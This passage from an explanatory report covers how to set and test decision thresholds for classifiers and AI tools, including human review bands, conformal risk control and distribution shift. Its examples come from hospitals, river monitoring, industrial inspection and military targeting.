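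They make a similar complaint about minimum sensitivities, such as the hospital board's limit of one miss in five in the opening example. Catching 80% of patients may require a cut-off of 3% on one ward and 15% on another. The board's limit is easy to test and explain, but it does not specify how many false alarms the hospital will accept for each extra patient it catches.

### Adding a person who can check

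There is often a third option, which is to examine the case more closely before deciding. C. K. Chow analysed this option for pattern-recognition machines in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). Under Chow's rule, a machine declines to decide whenever the expected cost of its best guess exceeds the cost of declining. The physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer developed a similar rule for medicine in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980). Under it, a doctor should withhold treatment below a "testing" threshold, treat without further tests above a "test-treatment" threshold, and order the test only in between.

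A test is worth ordering only if its result could change what the doctor does. A text from the US National Academies gives the example of an exercise test that leaves the probability of heart disease at 0.98 if the result is abnormal and 0.76 if it is normal. A doctor who would treat at 0.76 would treat after either result, and so gains nothing from the test. Similarly, human review of a software output is worthwhile only if it could change what is done.

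Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, supply convenient figures. Their software predicts whether the Columbia River will be warmer than 18°C, which can harm salmon. They set the cost of a missed warm day at 100, a false alarm at 3 and an expert review at 1. These values are illustrative, not measurements. For a day with probability p of being warm, the expected costs are

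- no alarm: 100p
- automatic alarm: 3(1 − p)
- review by a perfect expert: 1

On a hospital ward, the equivalents would be ordinary care, sending the response team at once, and having a nurse read the chart first.

Review has a lower expected cost than no alarm when 1 < 100p, which means p is above 0.01. It has a lower expected cost than an automatic alarm when 1 < 3(1 − p), which means p is below 0.667. The expert should therefore review every day on which p is between 0.01 and 0.667. Without an expert, the rule would switch from no alarm to alarm at p = 3/103, or about 0.029.

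The band exists only if a review costs less than C_FP × C_FN / (C_FP + C_FN), which is the expected cost at the point where the two automatic choices are equally good. In this example, that limit is about 2.9. If a review cost 3, the best policy would be to send no cases to the expert, however accurate she was.

### When the reviewer makes mistakes

Now suppose the expert is wrong 10% of the time, whatever the true answer. A review still costs 1, but it also carries a 10% chance of an error, which is a miss if the day is warm and a false alarm if it is not:

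1 + 0.1 × [100p + 3(1 − p)] = 1.3 + 9.7p.

Review is better than no alarm when 1.3 + 9.7p < 100p, so 90.3p > 1.3 and p must be above about 0.014. It is better than an automatic alarm when 1.3 + 9.7p < 3 − 3p, so 12.7p < 1.7 and p must be below about 0.134. The review band has shrunk from 0.01–0.667 to 0.014–0.134, almost entirely because the upper limit has fallen.

On a day with a 30% risk, sounding the alarm automatically has a lower expected cost than sending the day to the expert. The automatic alarm has an expected cost of 2.1, all of it from possible false alarms. Sending the day to the expert costs 1 for the review, about 0.2 for the false alarms she would let through, and 3 for the chance that she wrongly dismisses a warm day, for a total of 4.2. At this level of risk, the alarm would sound anyway, so all she can do is cancel it. Cancelling saves 3 when she is right and costs 100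 when she is wrong. At a risk of 3%, even an imperfect check is worth having.

For any reviewer error rate e and review cost c_h, the band runs from

(c_h + e × C_FP) / [(1 − e) × C_FN + e × C_FP]

to

[(1 − e) × C_FP − c_h] / [(1 − e) × C_FP + e × C_FN].

With the river costs, the two limits meet when e reaches about 33%, and beyond that no case is worth reviewing.

The shrinking band may overstate the damage, because a sensible reviewer would not apply the same standard to every case. Mungan, in *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making*, criticises Pauker and Kassirer's model for assuming that each test has a fixed sensitivity and specificity. Many tests give a result on a scale, and the best cutoff depends on how likely the disease was before the test. Mungan shows that ignoring this leads to too little testing. Suppose the river expert cancels an alarm only when she is nearly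 certain it is false, so that she misses 1% of warm days and keeps 30% of false alarms. At a 30% risk, her review now costs 1.9, slightly less than the automatic alarm, though she is right less often than before. Telling reviewers which mistake is worse may therefore help more than making them more accurate overall.

The calculation above also assumes that the automatic choice already reflects the costs. Many classifiers, including the one Yu and colleagues test, instead label a case positive only when its predicted probability is above 0.5. Such a classifier would treat a day with a 30% risk as safe, at an expected cost of 30. A review costing 4.2 would then seem worthwhile, even though sounding the alarm without a review would cost half as much as the review.

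The same distortion affects comparisons of whole systems. The review scheme that Yu and colleagues designed sent 44% of days to an expert and cut the average daily cost by 78% compared with the unadjusted classifier, to 0.567. Moving the automatic cut-off to suit the costs reduced the average to 0.596 without any reviews. An older rule based on Chow's, which uses the classifier's own confidence, reduced it further than either, to 0.416, and sent 31% of days for review. Before paying for reviewers, an organisation should check how much it could save by moving the cut-off.

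### When there are too few reviewers

A review band may contain more cases than staff can review. If they have time for only k, they should review the k cases with the largest expected saving, which is the cost of the best automatic choice minus the cost of a review. Yu and colleagues prove that this is optimal when each review affects only its own case. The table uses the river costs again.

| Probability of a true problem | Best automatic choice | Its expected cost | Saving from a perfect reviewer | Saving from a reviewer who errs 10% of the time |
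|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | No alarm | 0.50 | −0.50 | −0.85 |
| 0.02 | No alarm | 2.00 | 1.00 | 0.51 |
| 0.03 | Alarm | 2.91 | 1.91 | 1.32 |
| 0.10 | Alarm | 2.70 | 1.70 | 0.43 |
| 0.30 | Alarm | 2.10 | 1.10 | −2.11 |
| 0.60 | Alarm | 1.20 | 0.20 | −5.92 |

If there is time for two reviews, a perfect reviewer should take the cases scored 0.03 and 0.10, while the imperfect one should take those scored 0.03 and 0.02. Neither should start with the highest scores, although many people would sort a work queue that way. Muric and Minton show that when both errors are equally bad and reviewers are perfect, the cases most worth reviewing are those with scores closest to 0.5. Unequal costs move that point, in this example to about 0.03.

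Each additional review saves less than the one before, and eventually a review costs more than it saves. Unlike a limit on reviews, a quota can therefore require reviews that add cost. If a manager requires the imperfect reviewer to check four of these six cases, the fourth review adds cost because only three cases are worth checking.

Cases are easy to rank by the saving from review when they arrive in a batch, such as yesterday's benefit claims. On a ward, alerts arrive one at a time, and a nurse has to decide whether to review each patient before she knows who will deteriorate later. The hospital therefore has to estimate from past shifts how large a saving justifies a review. That figure should be higher on busy nights, so two patients with the same risk may get different treatment.

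### Training the software to hand over cases

Experts are better at some cases than others, although so far the reviewer has had one error rate for all cases. In learning to defer, developers train the software on records of its own answers and a person's, so that it learns which cases to hand over. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (2026) sets out the penalty that the training tries to minimise, which is for the software's error if it decides and for the person's error if it defers. When all errors are equally bad and reviews are free, the best rule is to defer whenever the person is more likely than the software to be right about that case.

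Suppose a model reads chest scans correctly 95% of the time and a radiologist 90%. If the model's accuracy is only 70% on patients who have had lung surgery, and the radiologist's is still 90%, those patients' scans should go to the radiologist, even though the model is more accurate overall. People can outperform a well-calibrated model because they know things that are not in its data, such as what the patient said that morning.

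Developers can add a fixed charge for consulting each expert, as *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* (2025) does. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) tests a method for choosing among several people, using three groups who sorted images into ten categories. The researchers added noise so that each group was reliable on only some of the categories. The method learned to send images to the more suitable groups and was more accurate than a comparison method. Because the researchers created the differences in skill, the result doesn't show that the method would detect subtler differences among nurses or analysts.

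The method needs many cases on which both the software and the person gave an answer, and those records go out of date as people gain experience, get tired or leave, a problem that *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) addresses. The method can also do badly with little data. Yu and colleagues tried two simplified versions on the river task, and their daily costs were 1.05 and 1.31, whereas a perfect expert who checked every day would have cost 1. The comparison was somewhat unfair to the method because the simulated expert in the training data was wrong 10% of the time on every kind of day, so there was no pattern of human strengths to learn.

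### When low confidence is a good reason to hand over

A simpler approach is to hand over to a person every case on which the software's confidence is low. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (Doku, 2026) shows that raising the required confidence never lowers the accuracy of the decisions left to the software, provided there are no "inversion zones". An inversion zone is a range of confidence in which the software is right more often, on average, than it is across all cases above that range. An organisation can look for these zones before release by grouping test cases by confidence and comparing the accuracy of the groups.

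Doku found none in a test on 10,000 hospital stays, in which software assigned patients to care pathways. Accuracy rose steadily from 23% in the lowest of five confidence bands to 94% in the highest. But at a required confidence of 0.8, the software would have handled only 3% of the cases, with 93% accuracy, and left the rest to staff.

On film ratings, the approach worked for new users but failed on ratings from a later period. The software measured confidence by how many past ratings it had for a user or film. For new users, dropping the least certain predictions reduced the average error at every step. When Doku tested the software on the later ratings, dropping the least certain 10% reduced the error from 1.027 to 1.021, but dropping 25% increased it to 1.035. The measure had given high confidence to predictions for people with long rating histories whose tastes had since changed. Resetting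 the cut-offs on recent data did not help, because the measure still ranked the cases in the wrong order. Disagreement among five copies of the model was a better guide to its errors.

Doku concludes that low confidence is a reliable signal when the software lacks data, but not when conditions have changed. The evidence that it fails comes mainly from this one set of film ratings, but something similar could happen in a hospital. The software's confidence may be highest for a common type of patient just after the hospital has changed how it treats those patients.

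The theorem covers only the decisions left to the software, not those sent for review. Yu and colleagues show that review raises overall accuracy only if the reviewer is right more often than the software on the cases she receives. In their test, the software was right on 93% of those cases. A simulated reviewer with 90% accuracy lowered overall accuracy from 92.7% to 91.3%, while one with 95% accuracy raised it to 93.6%.

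### Comparing cut-offs when people disagree about costs

Decision curve analysis, which Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin introduced in 2006, compares options across a range of views on how bad a miss is relative to a false alert, so nobody has to settle on a single ratio beforehand. It uses a measure called net benefit, which Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019) explain in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*. Net benefit is the number of true alerts minus the weighted number of false alerts, all divided by the number of patients. The weight reflects how bad a false alert is relative to a miss, so if a miss is nine times as bad, each false alert counts as one-ninth of a true one.

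The table shows the net benefit per 10,000 patients for the two cut-offs in the opening example. Among 10,000 patients, cut-off A gave 400 true and 950 false alerts, and cut-off B gave 300 true and 285 false alerts.

| How bad a miss is | Equivalent probability threshold | Cut-off A | Cut-off B | Alert for every patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 false alarms | 20% | 163 | 229 | −1,875 |
| 9 false alarms | 10% | 294 | 268 | −556 |
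| 19 false alarms | 5% | 350 | 285 | 0 |
| 99 false alarms | 1% | 390 | 297 | 404 |

Cut-off A catches 100 more patients but raises 665 more false alarms, so it is better for anyone who would accept more than 6.65 false alarms to catch one more patient. If the doctors would accept up to 19 and the nurses up to 9, they can agree on cut-off A without resolving their disagreement. If the nurses would accept only 4, they would not choose cut-off A, and the hospital would have to settle the dispute. For anyone who thinks a miss is as bad as 99 false alarms, sending a nurse to every patient would be better than using the score.

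Vickers and colleagues say people should first agree on a reasonable range of thresholds by thinking about harm. They warn against finding the range in which a model looks good and then telling patients to use a threshold from it. *Development and validation of a machine learning model predicting post-tonsillectomy hemorrhage* shows how easily other considerations can affect the range. It uses thresholds from 5% to 20% for the risk of bleeding after tonsil surgery. It sets the upper limit below the risk at which it would be unreasonable not to intervene, which is a judgement about harm. But it sets the lower limit simply to exceed the usual bleeding rate of 0.8% to 3.5%. If closer observation requires few resources, it might be worth providing even at a risk of 3%.

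According to Vickers, Cronin and colleagues in *Extensions to decision curve analysis* (2008), one attraction of the method is that researchers can apply it without outside data on costs and preferences. The published version of Van Calster and colleagues' guidance, *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025), lists a measure of this kind among the essential results to report for a medical model. Like the opening example, net benefit assumes that staff respond properly to each true alert.

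### How far the assumptions hold

The cost formula needs accurate probabilities near the cut-off, which are hard to get when misses are costly and the cut-off is low. If the river software reports a risk of 0.5% for days whose real risk is 3%, it takes no action, at an expected cost of 3 per day, whereas review by even the imperfect expert would have reduced this to 1.6. Yu and colleagues estimated the risk of error from 1,195 examples, only about 100 of which were errors. That is very few for telling a 1% risk from a 2% risk, and they think a longer record may be needed. Their estimator ranked the software's errors slightly better than the confidence rule did, but led to higher costs.

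*Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule stops being optimal when the probabilities contain errors. It reports that using a separate cut-off for each category gave better results on satellite and aerial images. Calibration can also get worse once the software is in use.

Maganti (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation*, argues that calibration is the wrong target. On images of blood vessels in the eye, a standard recalibration method didn't improve the choice of which pixels to send to a person. The argument holds if the organisation always reviews a fixed share of cases, because then only the order of the cases matters, and the recalibration method doesn't change it. The argument does not hold for a threshold derived from costs, as the earlier example of doubled risks showed. The method also barely changed the calibration error, so the experiment is weak evidence about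 the value of good calibration. Yu and colleagues tested a deliberately overconfident classifier, and replacing its raw confidence with an estimate learned from past errors cut the daily cost from 1.48 to 0.57.

The formula's least realistic assumption is probably that the reviewer is equally likely to err on every case. Patients whom the software misses may also look healthy to a nurse, especially if she reads the same chart. Suppose that, among cases with a 2% risk, a reviewer misses half of the true problems and wrongly flags 10% of the harmless cases. She is still right 89% of the time, but with the river costs, her review costs 2.3, while leaving the case alone costs 2. If her overall accuracy were the same but her errors were unrelated to the software's, review would cost about 1.5. An organisation therefore needs to measure reviewers' accuracy on the cases they will receive, separately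 for misses and false alarms.

### Whether harms can have a price

Many people object to deriving a threshold from costs because some harms have no price. *Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning*, a study of breast radiotherapy, treats the problem as a practical one, stating that the gain from a correct decision and the loss from a wrong one are unknown in most applications and that nobody can measure them. There is also the earlier moral objection to weighing a death against staff time at all.

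The usual reply is that anyone who sets a cut-off has already weighed misses against false alarms. If the scores are true probabilities, a cut-off of t implies that a miss is (1 − t)/t times as bad as a false alarm. On that assumption, the bedside warning system's arbitrary cut-off of 0.72 treated a needless alert as 2.6 times as bad as a missed patient, which few clinicians would defend. The later cut-off of 0.153 treated a miss as 5.5 times as bad as a needless alert. Refusing to set a cut-off also implies a weighting, because sending a nurse to nobody gives no weight to misses, and sending one to everybody gives no weight to the nurse's time. Vickers and colleagues suggest asking doctors how many biopsies they would do to find one dangerous cancer, which they can answer without naming a price.

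This reply shows that a trade-off exists, but the implied ratio may not reflect what anyone values. A hospital with two nurses on duty may use a high cut-off because it cannot hire a third, in which case the ratio reflects its staffing. People can also accept weighing two harms to the same patient but object to weighing harm to one person against harm to another. That objection is most serious in war, where a false alarm may kill a civilian and a miss may kill a soldier.

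Michael Santoro, a professor of management, argues in an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point that armed forces should still fix this balance in advance. He uses the example of a white van that may be carrying explosives. Critics say that judging such a van depends on context that no one can write down. Santoro replies that developers can in principle build into a model any cues regular enough to guide a soldier. If the situation is too new for a model, he adds, a tired soldier under pressure is unlikely to do better. He thinks doctrine, law and political leaders should determine how much risk to civilians is acceptable.

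He is right that a soldier with seconds to decide should not have to settle that question. But the formula needs a probability as well as the costs, and commanders can set only the costs in advance. For a van unlike any in the training data, the software's estimate may mean very little, and a soldier who has watched the street all morning may have information that the software lacks. A force may also want to set limits that apply whatever the ratio, such as a minimum certainty that a target is military, and use the formula only for cases that meet them.

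## How much testing shows that a threshold is met

An acceptance threshold applies to all the cases a system will meet, but testers see only a sample. Suppose a vehicle-recognition tool must be right at least 85% of the time, and it correctly identifies 45 of 50 test vehicles (90%). A tool with a true rate of exactly 85% would do at least that well in about 22% of such tests, so the result is weak evidence that the tool meets its threshold. An organisation can guard against lucky samples by requiring a level of confidence as well as a level of performance.

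### Showing 90% sensitivity

Suppose a hospital requires its warning score to have a sensitivity of 90%, shown with 95% confidence, and tests the score on 100 patients who deteriorated. To provide that confidence, the pass mark must be high enough that a score with a true sensitivity of only 90% would reach it at most 5% of the time.

If the true sensitivity is 90%, each patient has a 10% chance of being a miss, and the probability of exactly k misses is

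C(100, k) × 0.1^k × 0.9^(100−k),

where C(100, k) is the number of ways to choose k patients out of 100. Adding up the terms gives a 5.8% chance of five misses or fewer and a 2.4% chance of four or fewer. A score that finds 95 of the 100 patients therefore narrowly fails, and one that finds 96 passes. Put another way, the lower confidence bound, which is the lowest true sensitivity that the result does not rule out, is 89.8% after 95 successes and 91.1% after 96.

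Good systems can often fail this test. A score with a true sensitivity of 95%, well above the required 90%, has only about a 44% chance of finding the 96 or more of 100 patients needed to pass. Lowering the confidence level to 90% would lower the pass mark to 95 and raise that chance to 62%, but a score with a true sensitivity of only just 90% would also pass more often. To raise the chance without lowering the confidence level, the hospital needs a larger test.

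| Deteriorating patients in the test | Number the score must find | Chance that a score with 95% true sensitivity passes | Patients needed if 5% deteriorate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | 29 | 23% | 580 |
| 50 | 49 | 28% | 1,000 |
| 100 | 96 | 44% | 2,000 |
| 200 | 188 | 80% | 4,000 |
| 300 | 279 | 95% | 6,000 |

The last column shows that most of the effort goes into finding enough true problems. On a ward where 5% of patients deteriorate, testers need the records of about 2,000 patients to find 100 who did. The other 1,900 let them estimate specificity to within about 1.4 percentage points if it is near 90%, but don't help them estimate sensitivity. A hospital can save time by picking out known deteriorations from its archive, but it has to make sure that it doesn't pick mainly the obvious ones.

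All these figures treat each patient as an independent trial. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues point out that a set of skin images often contains several pictures of the same person, and that dividing the data by patient may better show performance on new patients. Counting 100 pictures of 25 melanomas as 100 trials will overstate the confidence, because they carry less information than pictures of 100 different melanomas.

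### Rare failures and the rule of three

Some requirements concern failures so rare that testers hope to see none. If a system fails with probability p, the chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper confidence bound of roughly 3/n, known as the rule of three, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 300 trials without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 1 in 100. Showing that the rate is no higher than 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 failure-free trials.

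Researchers use the rule widely in drug safety. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting*, a study of an inhaled painkiller, planned for 1,250 patients so that, if none had liver problems, the researchers could be 95% confident that the rate was below 2.4 per 1,000. But they expected about 16 cases, so they added a comparison group. The 3 in the formula applies only to 95% confidence. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* recommends a more general formula for other levels, which replaces the 3 with about 2.3 for 90% confidence and 4.6 for 99%.

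A single failure raises the upper bound to about 4.7/n. A team that sees one failure in 3,000 trials therefore has not shown that its system meets a limit of 1 in 1,000, and would need about 4,750 trials in total with no second failure. Even a system that fails on average once in 10,000 trials, a tenth of the limit, has about a one-in-four chance of failing at least once in 3,000.

The bound is the highest rate consistent with the data, but it is easy to misread as an estimate. After a small test, it may be far above the true rate. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that the rule can suggest that unobserved side effects are more frequent than they are. The count of zero also has to be accurate. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises asking how thoroughly the investigators looked, and for how long. If a test of targeting software records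 a wrong identification only when an analyst happens to notice it, the test could easily show no failures in 3,000 trials even if the software made errors.

### Subgroups and updates

The same arithmetic applies to each group of cases separately, and the samples soon become too small. Suppose 20 of the 100 deteriorating patients are under 40. Even if the score finds all 20, the lower confidence bound for younger patients is only 86%, so 20 patients are too few to show a sensitivity of 90%. Showing that would require at least 29 deteriorating patients under 40, with no misses.

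Requiring every group to pass also makes a good system more likely to fail. If a hospital tests five age groups with 200 deteriorating patients in each, a score with 95% sensitivity in every group has an 80% chance of passing in any one group but only a 32% chance of passing in all five. Even this test would need about 20,000 patients to include 1,000 who deteriorate.

An overall performance figure can hide failures in one group of cases. Kroll and Berzins (2022), in *Understanding, Assessing, and Mitigating Safety Risks in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, a report from the US Naval Postgraduate School, describe software that identifies aircraft parts, most of them from fixed-wing aircraft. The software could get every helicopter part wrong and still have a good average. Kroll and Berzins add that no statistical procedure will find the right groups by itself, so testers need subject experts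 to say which differences matter.

Three thousand failure-free trials are evidence only about the version tested. If the vendor changes the model every month, applying the 1-in-1,000 limit strictly would require 3,000 new trials every month. Few organisations could run that many, and for a small change it is probably excessive. Rerunning the old cases will at least show whether the update broke something that used to work. But developers who have seen those cases may have fitted the new version to them, perhaps unintentionally. Kroll and Berzins cite a study in which researchers rebuilt standard image tests with new pictures, and leading models did poorly on the new versions.

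Repeated attempts also give a weak system more chances to pass by luck. A score with a true sensitivity of exactly 90% passes the 100-patient test 2.4% of the time. If a vendor submits ten versions with this same sensitivity, and the hospital tests each on 100 new patients, the chance that at least one passes is about 21%. The hospital could keep this overall risk below 5% by allowing each attempt a 0.5% chance of a lucky pass. The pass mark would then be 98 out of 100, which a score with 95% sensitivity reaches only 12% of the time.

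### Why the threshold comes before the final test

So far the system and its cut-off have been fixed before the test. Now suppose the hospital takes its 100 deteriorating patients and picks the highest cut-off that catches 90 of them. It can truthfully report a sensitivity of 90% on those patients, but it could do so however good or bad the score was, because it chose the cut-off to produce that figure. On new patients, a cut-off chosen this way will have an average sensitivity of 89.1%, and there is a 58% chance that its true sensitivity is below 90%.

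The shortfall is small here because the hospital adjusted only one number. It grows when a team also tries several models, ways of cleaning the data and definitions of deterioration, and keeps the combination that scores best. The usual remedy is to tune everything on one set of cases, make no further changes, and test once on a set that nobody has used. The team also has to choose the pass mark before testing, as Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires.

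Xiang, Yu and Xu (2026), in *When accuracy hides risk*, took unusual care to fix their thresholds before testing. They tested software for keyhole gallbladder surgery that checks whether the surgeon has exposed the anatomy clearly enough to start clipping. Before downloading the correct answers for their 300 test videos, they computed digital fingerprints of 34 files, including the protocol, models and thresholds, so that any later change would show. They then ran the test once. They recorded the fingerprints internally, without an outside timestamp, so readers still have to trust their account of the order of events.

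A study of steel inspection shows the benefit of fixing a threshold early and the drawback of fixing a poor one. In *RobustDefect-LLM*, Düşünmez and Gümüşkaya (2026) built software that sorts pictures of steel surfaces into six kinds of defect. It sends a picture to a human inspector if its confidence is below 0.90 or if its two most likely answers are within 0.10 of each other. They chose these values during development, without a systematic search, and fixed them before the final test on 270 pictures.

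The software classified 268 of the 270 pictures correctly. The rule sent 237 pictures, or 88%, to human review, including both that the software got wrong. Assuming that the inspector would have corrected both errors, this took almost 120 reviews per error. The software was right on all 33 pictures that it kept, but the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy on these runs from 89.4% to 100%. The test therefore does not show that the unreviewed decisions are any more accurate than the 99.3% the software achieved on all the pictures.

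A cut-off of 0.60 would have caught the same two errors with 14 reviews instead of 237. Both errors had a confidence below 0.60, as did only 12 correct answers, and the software was right on all 223 pictures between 0.60 and 0.90. But choosing 0.60 on this evidence would mean fitting the threshold to two errors, and a third might well have had a confidence of 0.70. The result is a good reason to try a lower cut-off on new pictures. Düşünmez and Gümüşkaya do not claim more than that, and recommend recalibrating the thresholds on representative data before a factory uses them.

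### Choosing a cut-off with a guaranteed average error

Conformal risk control is a way to choose a routing threshold on past cases without the optimism of the hospital's first attempt. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, describe a procedure that works with any model, however badly calibrated. The user chooses a loss, such as 1 for a deteriorating patient who gets no alert and 0 for one who does, and a limit α on its average. The procedure then goes through the possible cut-offs on n past cases and picks the least cautious one for which

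(total loss on the n cases + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α,

where B is the largest loss that one case can cause. With 100 deteriorating patients and a limit of 10%, this means (misses + 1)/101 ≤ 0.10, which allows nine misses. The hospital should choose the cut-off that catches 91 of the patients, not 90.

The extra miss represents the next patient, for whom the procedure assumes the worst. The procedure guarantees that the expected loss on that patient is at most α if the old cases and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that they were equally likely to come in any order. The new patient is then equally likely to be any of the 101, so the average loss over all of them limits her expected loss. Random draws from an unchanging stream of patients are exchangeable.

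The loss must also never rise as the cut-off becomes more cautious. The number of missed patients meets this condition, but the share of alerts that are false does not, because it can rise or fall as the cut-off moves. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the procedure can fail badly for such losses, and *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) extends the theory to some of them.

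The procedure works as intended when its assumptions hold. Angelopoulos and colleagues applied it to software that marks polyps in pictures of the gut, with a limit of 10% on the average share of polyp pixels missed. They divided the data at random 1,000 times, each time using 1,000 pictures to choose the cut-off and 781 to check it. The average share missed was 9.87%.

The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that the average is taken over both the new case and the past cases used to set the cut-off. A hospital has only one set of past cases, which may by chance give a poor cut-off. The table compares three ways of using the same 100 patients.

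| Patients caught at the chosen cut-off | Average sensitivity on new patients | Chance that the true sensitivity is below 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 90 of 100 (no margin) | 89.1% | 58% |
| 91 of 100 (conformal risk control) | 90.1% | 45% |
| 96 of 100 (95% confidence) | 95.0% | 2.4% |

Conformal risk control keeps average sensitivity on target, but nearly half of the hospitals that used it this way would end up with a sensitivity slightly below 90%. A hospital that wants to be confident about its own cut-off needs the approach in the third row and must accept more alerts. Related methods offer this stronger guarantee for other kinds of loss.

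### Which cases the average covers

An average can also hide which patients the errors affect. In *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied software that predicts whether lung cancer patients will die within two years. It releases patients without review if it classifies them as low-risk, and sends the rest to a person. They set the cut-off with conformal prediction, a special case of the same method, so that the software's predictions would include the true outcome for 90% of all patients.

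After a correction for the lower death rate in the new group of patients, the software included the true outcome for 91% of patients, as intended, and the share needing review fell from 100% to about 43%. But it released from review 39% of the patients who went on to die. Because only 23% of the group died, a system could reach 90% overall by including the true outcome for every survivor but only 56% of those who died.

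A separate cut-off for the patients who died reduced the releases among them to 1.7%, but sent 96% of all patients to review because the data included too few deaths. With a limit of 10%, the formula needs at least nine deaths, because with eight even a perfect record gives 1/9, or 11%. The 31 patients used to set the cut-off included about seven deaths on average. Li and colleagues had only 28 deaths in total, and used different patients to correct the scores, set the cut-off and check the result so that no death counted twice.

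Xiang and colleagues found a similar concentration of errors in the surgical videos, each of which three experts had judged. In 39 videos, two experts judged the video inadequate and the third disagreed. A cut-off that should have limited false approvals to 10% on average approved 8 of these (21%). A second check might be most useful in such disputed cases.

A more accurate model can wrongly approve more of the disputed videos if its cut-off is set to keep the average error the same. About 27% of the inadequate videos used in development were disputed. If the overall rate of false approvals stays at 10% and a better model halves the rate on clear cases from 6% to 3%, the rate on disputed ones rises from 21% to 29%. This happens because keeping the average fixed means lowering the cut-off, which lets more borderline cases through.

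The researchers also tried a stricter cut-off, which had to satisfy the 10% limit separately for disputed videos and several other groups. It approved 2 of the 39 videos, but it cut the share of adequate videos that the software approved in time from 35% to 10%. Because the sample is so small, the upper confidence bound on 2 out of 39 is 15%, so the test did not show that the stricter cut-off meets the 10% limit.

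### When live cases differ from the test cases

Distribution shift breaks the guarantee because new cases are no longer interchangeable with the old ones. Adhikary, Chabi and Mastmeyer (2026), in *Bound-Aware Per-Organ Recall Risk Control for Multi-Organ CT Segmentation*, tested this with software that outlines organs on CT scans. Using one of the methods with the stronger guarantee, they chose a cut-off for each of 12 organs so that the software would miss at most 10% of the organ on average. The limit held on further scans from the same collection. When they applied the same cut-offs to a second collection, which included many patients who had had surgery, the share missed exceeded the limit for 7 of the 12 organs. For the duodenum, it rose from 6% to 30%. Two of the five organs that stayed within the limit did so only because their cut-off was zero, at which the software marks the entire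 scan as the organ.

Other studies have reported similar results. In *Safe and reliable transport of prediction models to new healthcare settings*, which moved models between hospitals, the ordinary conformal method missed its target in 60% to 78% of evaluations, depending on the task. A version that gives more weight to past patients who resemble those at the new hospital missed it in 5% to 27%. This reweighting needs no new outcome data, but it assumes that similar patients have similar outcomes in both places, and it may not help much where they don't. *A Generalizable and Interpretable Framework for Molecular Subtype Classification*, a study of pancreatic tumours, aimed for 95% coverage and got about 85% on a second group of patients, even with a correction.

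The more dependable remedy is to reset the cut-off using local cases. *High performance white blood cell classification using ensemble CNNs* did so with 1,000 local samples and achieved 90.2% against a target of 90%. With only 25 local scans, Adhikary and colleagues restored a usable cut-off for six organs but not for the other six. Conformal risk control needed 10 to 15 scans for the first six, but with 25, more than a tenth of an organ was missed in up to 17% of individual scans.

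*Multi-Expert Conformal Risk Control for Pairwise LLM Judging in Open-Ended Dialogue* (2026) suggests choosing the cut-off again whenever drift passes a preset level, which takes little work because the model needs no retraining. Detecting the drift requires repeated checks while the system is in use, and the guarantee does not cover cases that arrive before a check detects the change.

### What no sample size covers

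A larger sample narrows the uncertainty only about cases like those in the test. If a targeting tool makes no errors in 3,000 trials in clear weather, its error rate in clear weather is probably below 1 in 1,000. Its error rate in a dust storm could still be any size, even after 30,000 more trials on clear days. Similarly, every one of the steel pictures shows a defect, so more pictures from that collection could not show what the software does with a flawless sheet.

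Testers can fill some gaps once they know about them, for example by constructing edge cases. Kroll and Berzins doubt that this will be enough in war. A navy looking for periscopes has many pictures of empty sea but few of periscopes, and it cannot be sure that simulated periscopes resemble the ones it will meet in a real conflict. If an adversary builds a new kind of vehicle, recognition software may not identify it as new. Kroll and Berzins also repeat an engineers' saying that tests can reveal problems but cannot show that there are none.

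They recommend writing down the conditions under which the evidence holds, monitoring whether those conditions are still true, and alerting the people who work with the system when they are not. A force could then warn its operators that the software has not been tested in dust as thick as the dust around them, but only if someone had listed visibility among the conditions and fitted a sensor to measure it.

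## Testing in expected conditions and in edge cases

Kroll and Berzins advise writing down the conditions under which the evidence holds. Testers can also use this list as a starting point. The listed conditions are the expected ones, and the system has to meet its acceptance threshold in them. Any other condition is a possible edge case, where testers mainly want to know how the system fails and whether a person finds out in time.

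### Defining the expected conditions

Engineers call this list the operational design domain. For a tool that recognises vehicles in aerial pictures, the list might specify the sensor, the angle of view, the terrain, the visibility and the types of vehicle. People should be able to check each entry during use. For example, "cloud cover below 20%" is easier to enforce than "good weather" because anyone can compare it with a weather report.

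*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) is a proposal for the US Defense Department. Its central requirement is that a developer support the claim that the system will do its job without unacceptable risk "while operating within its defined scope". A narrow scope makes that claim easier to support, so a vendor has a reason to define it narrowly, but a commander may then need the tool outside that scope. The framework also calls for fresh checks at intervals or after particular events, because conditions change.

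An edge case can quickly become an expected condition. *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) reports that in the first weeks of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Maven's image recognition was not adapted to snow, tanks or Ukraine. The Americans collected more satellite pictures and had companies retrain the software overnight. By May, according to *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), the XVIII Airborne Corps was frequently using Maven to help pass possible targets to the Ukrainians, up to 267 in one day. Ukrainian terrain had gone from an edge case to an expected condition in about three months. The number of targets indicates how much the corps used the software but doesn't measure its accuracy.

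### Looking for edge cases

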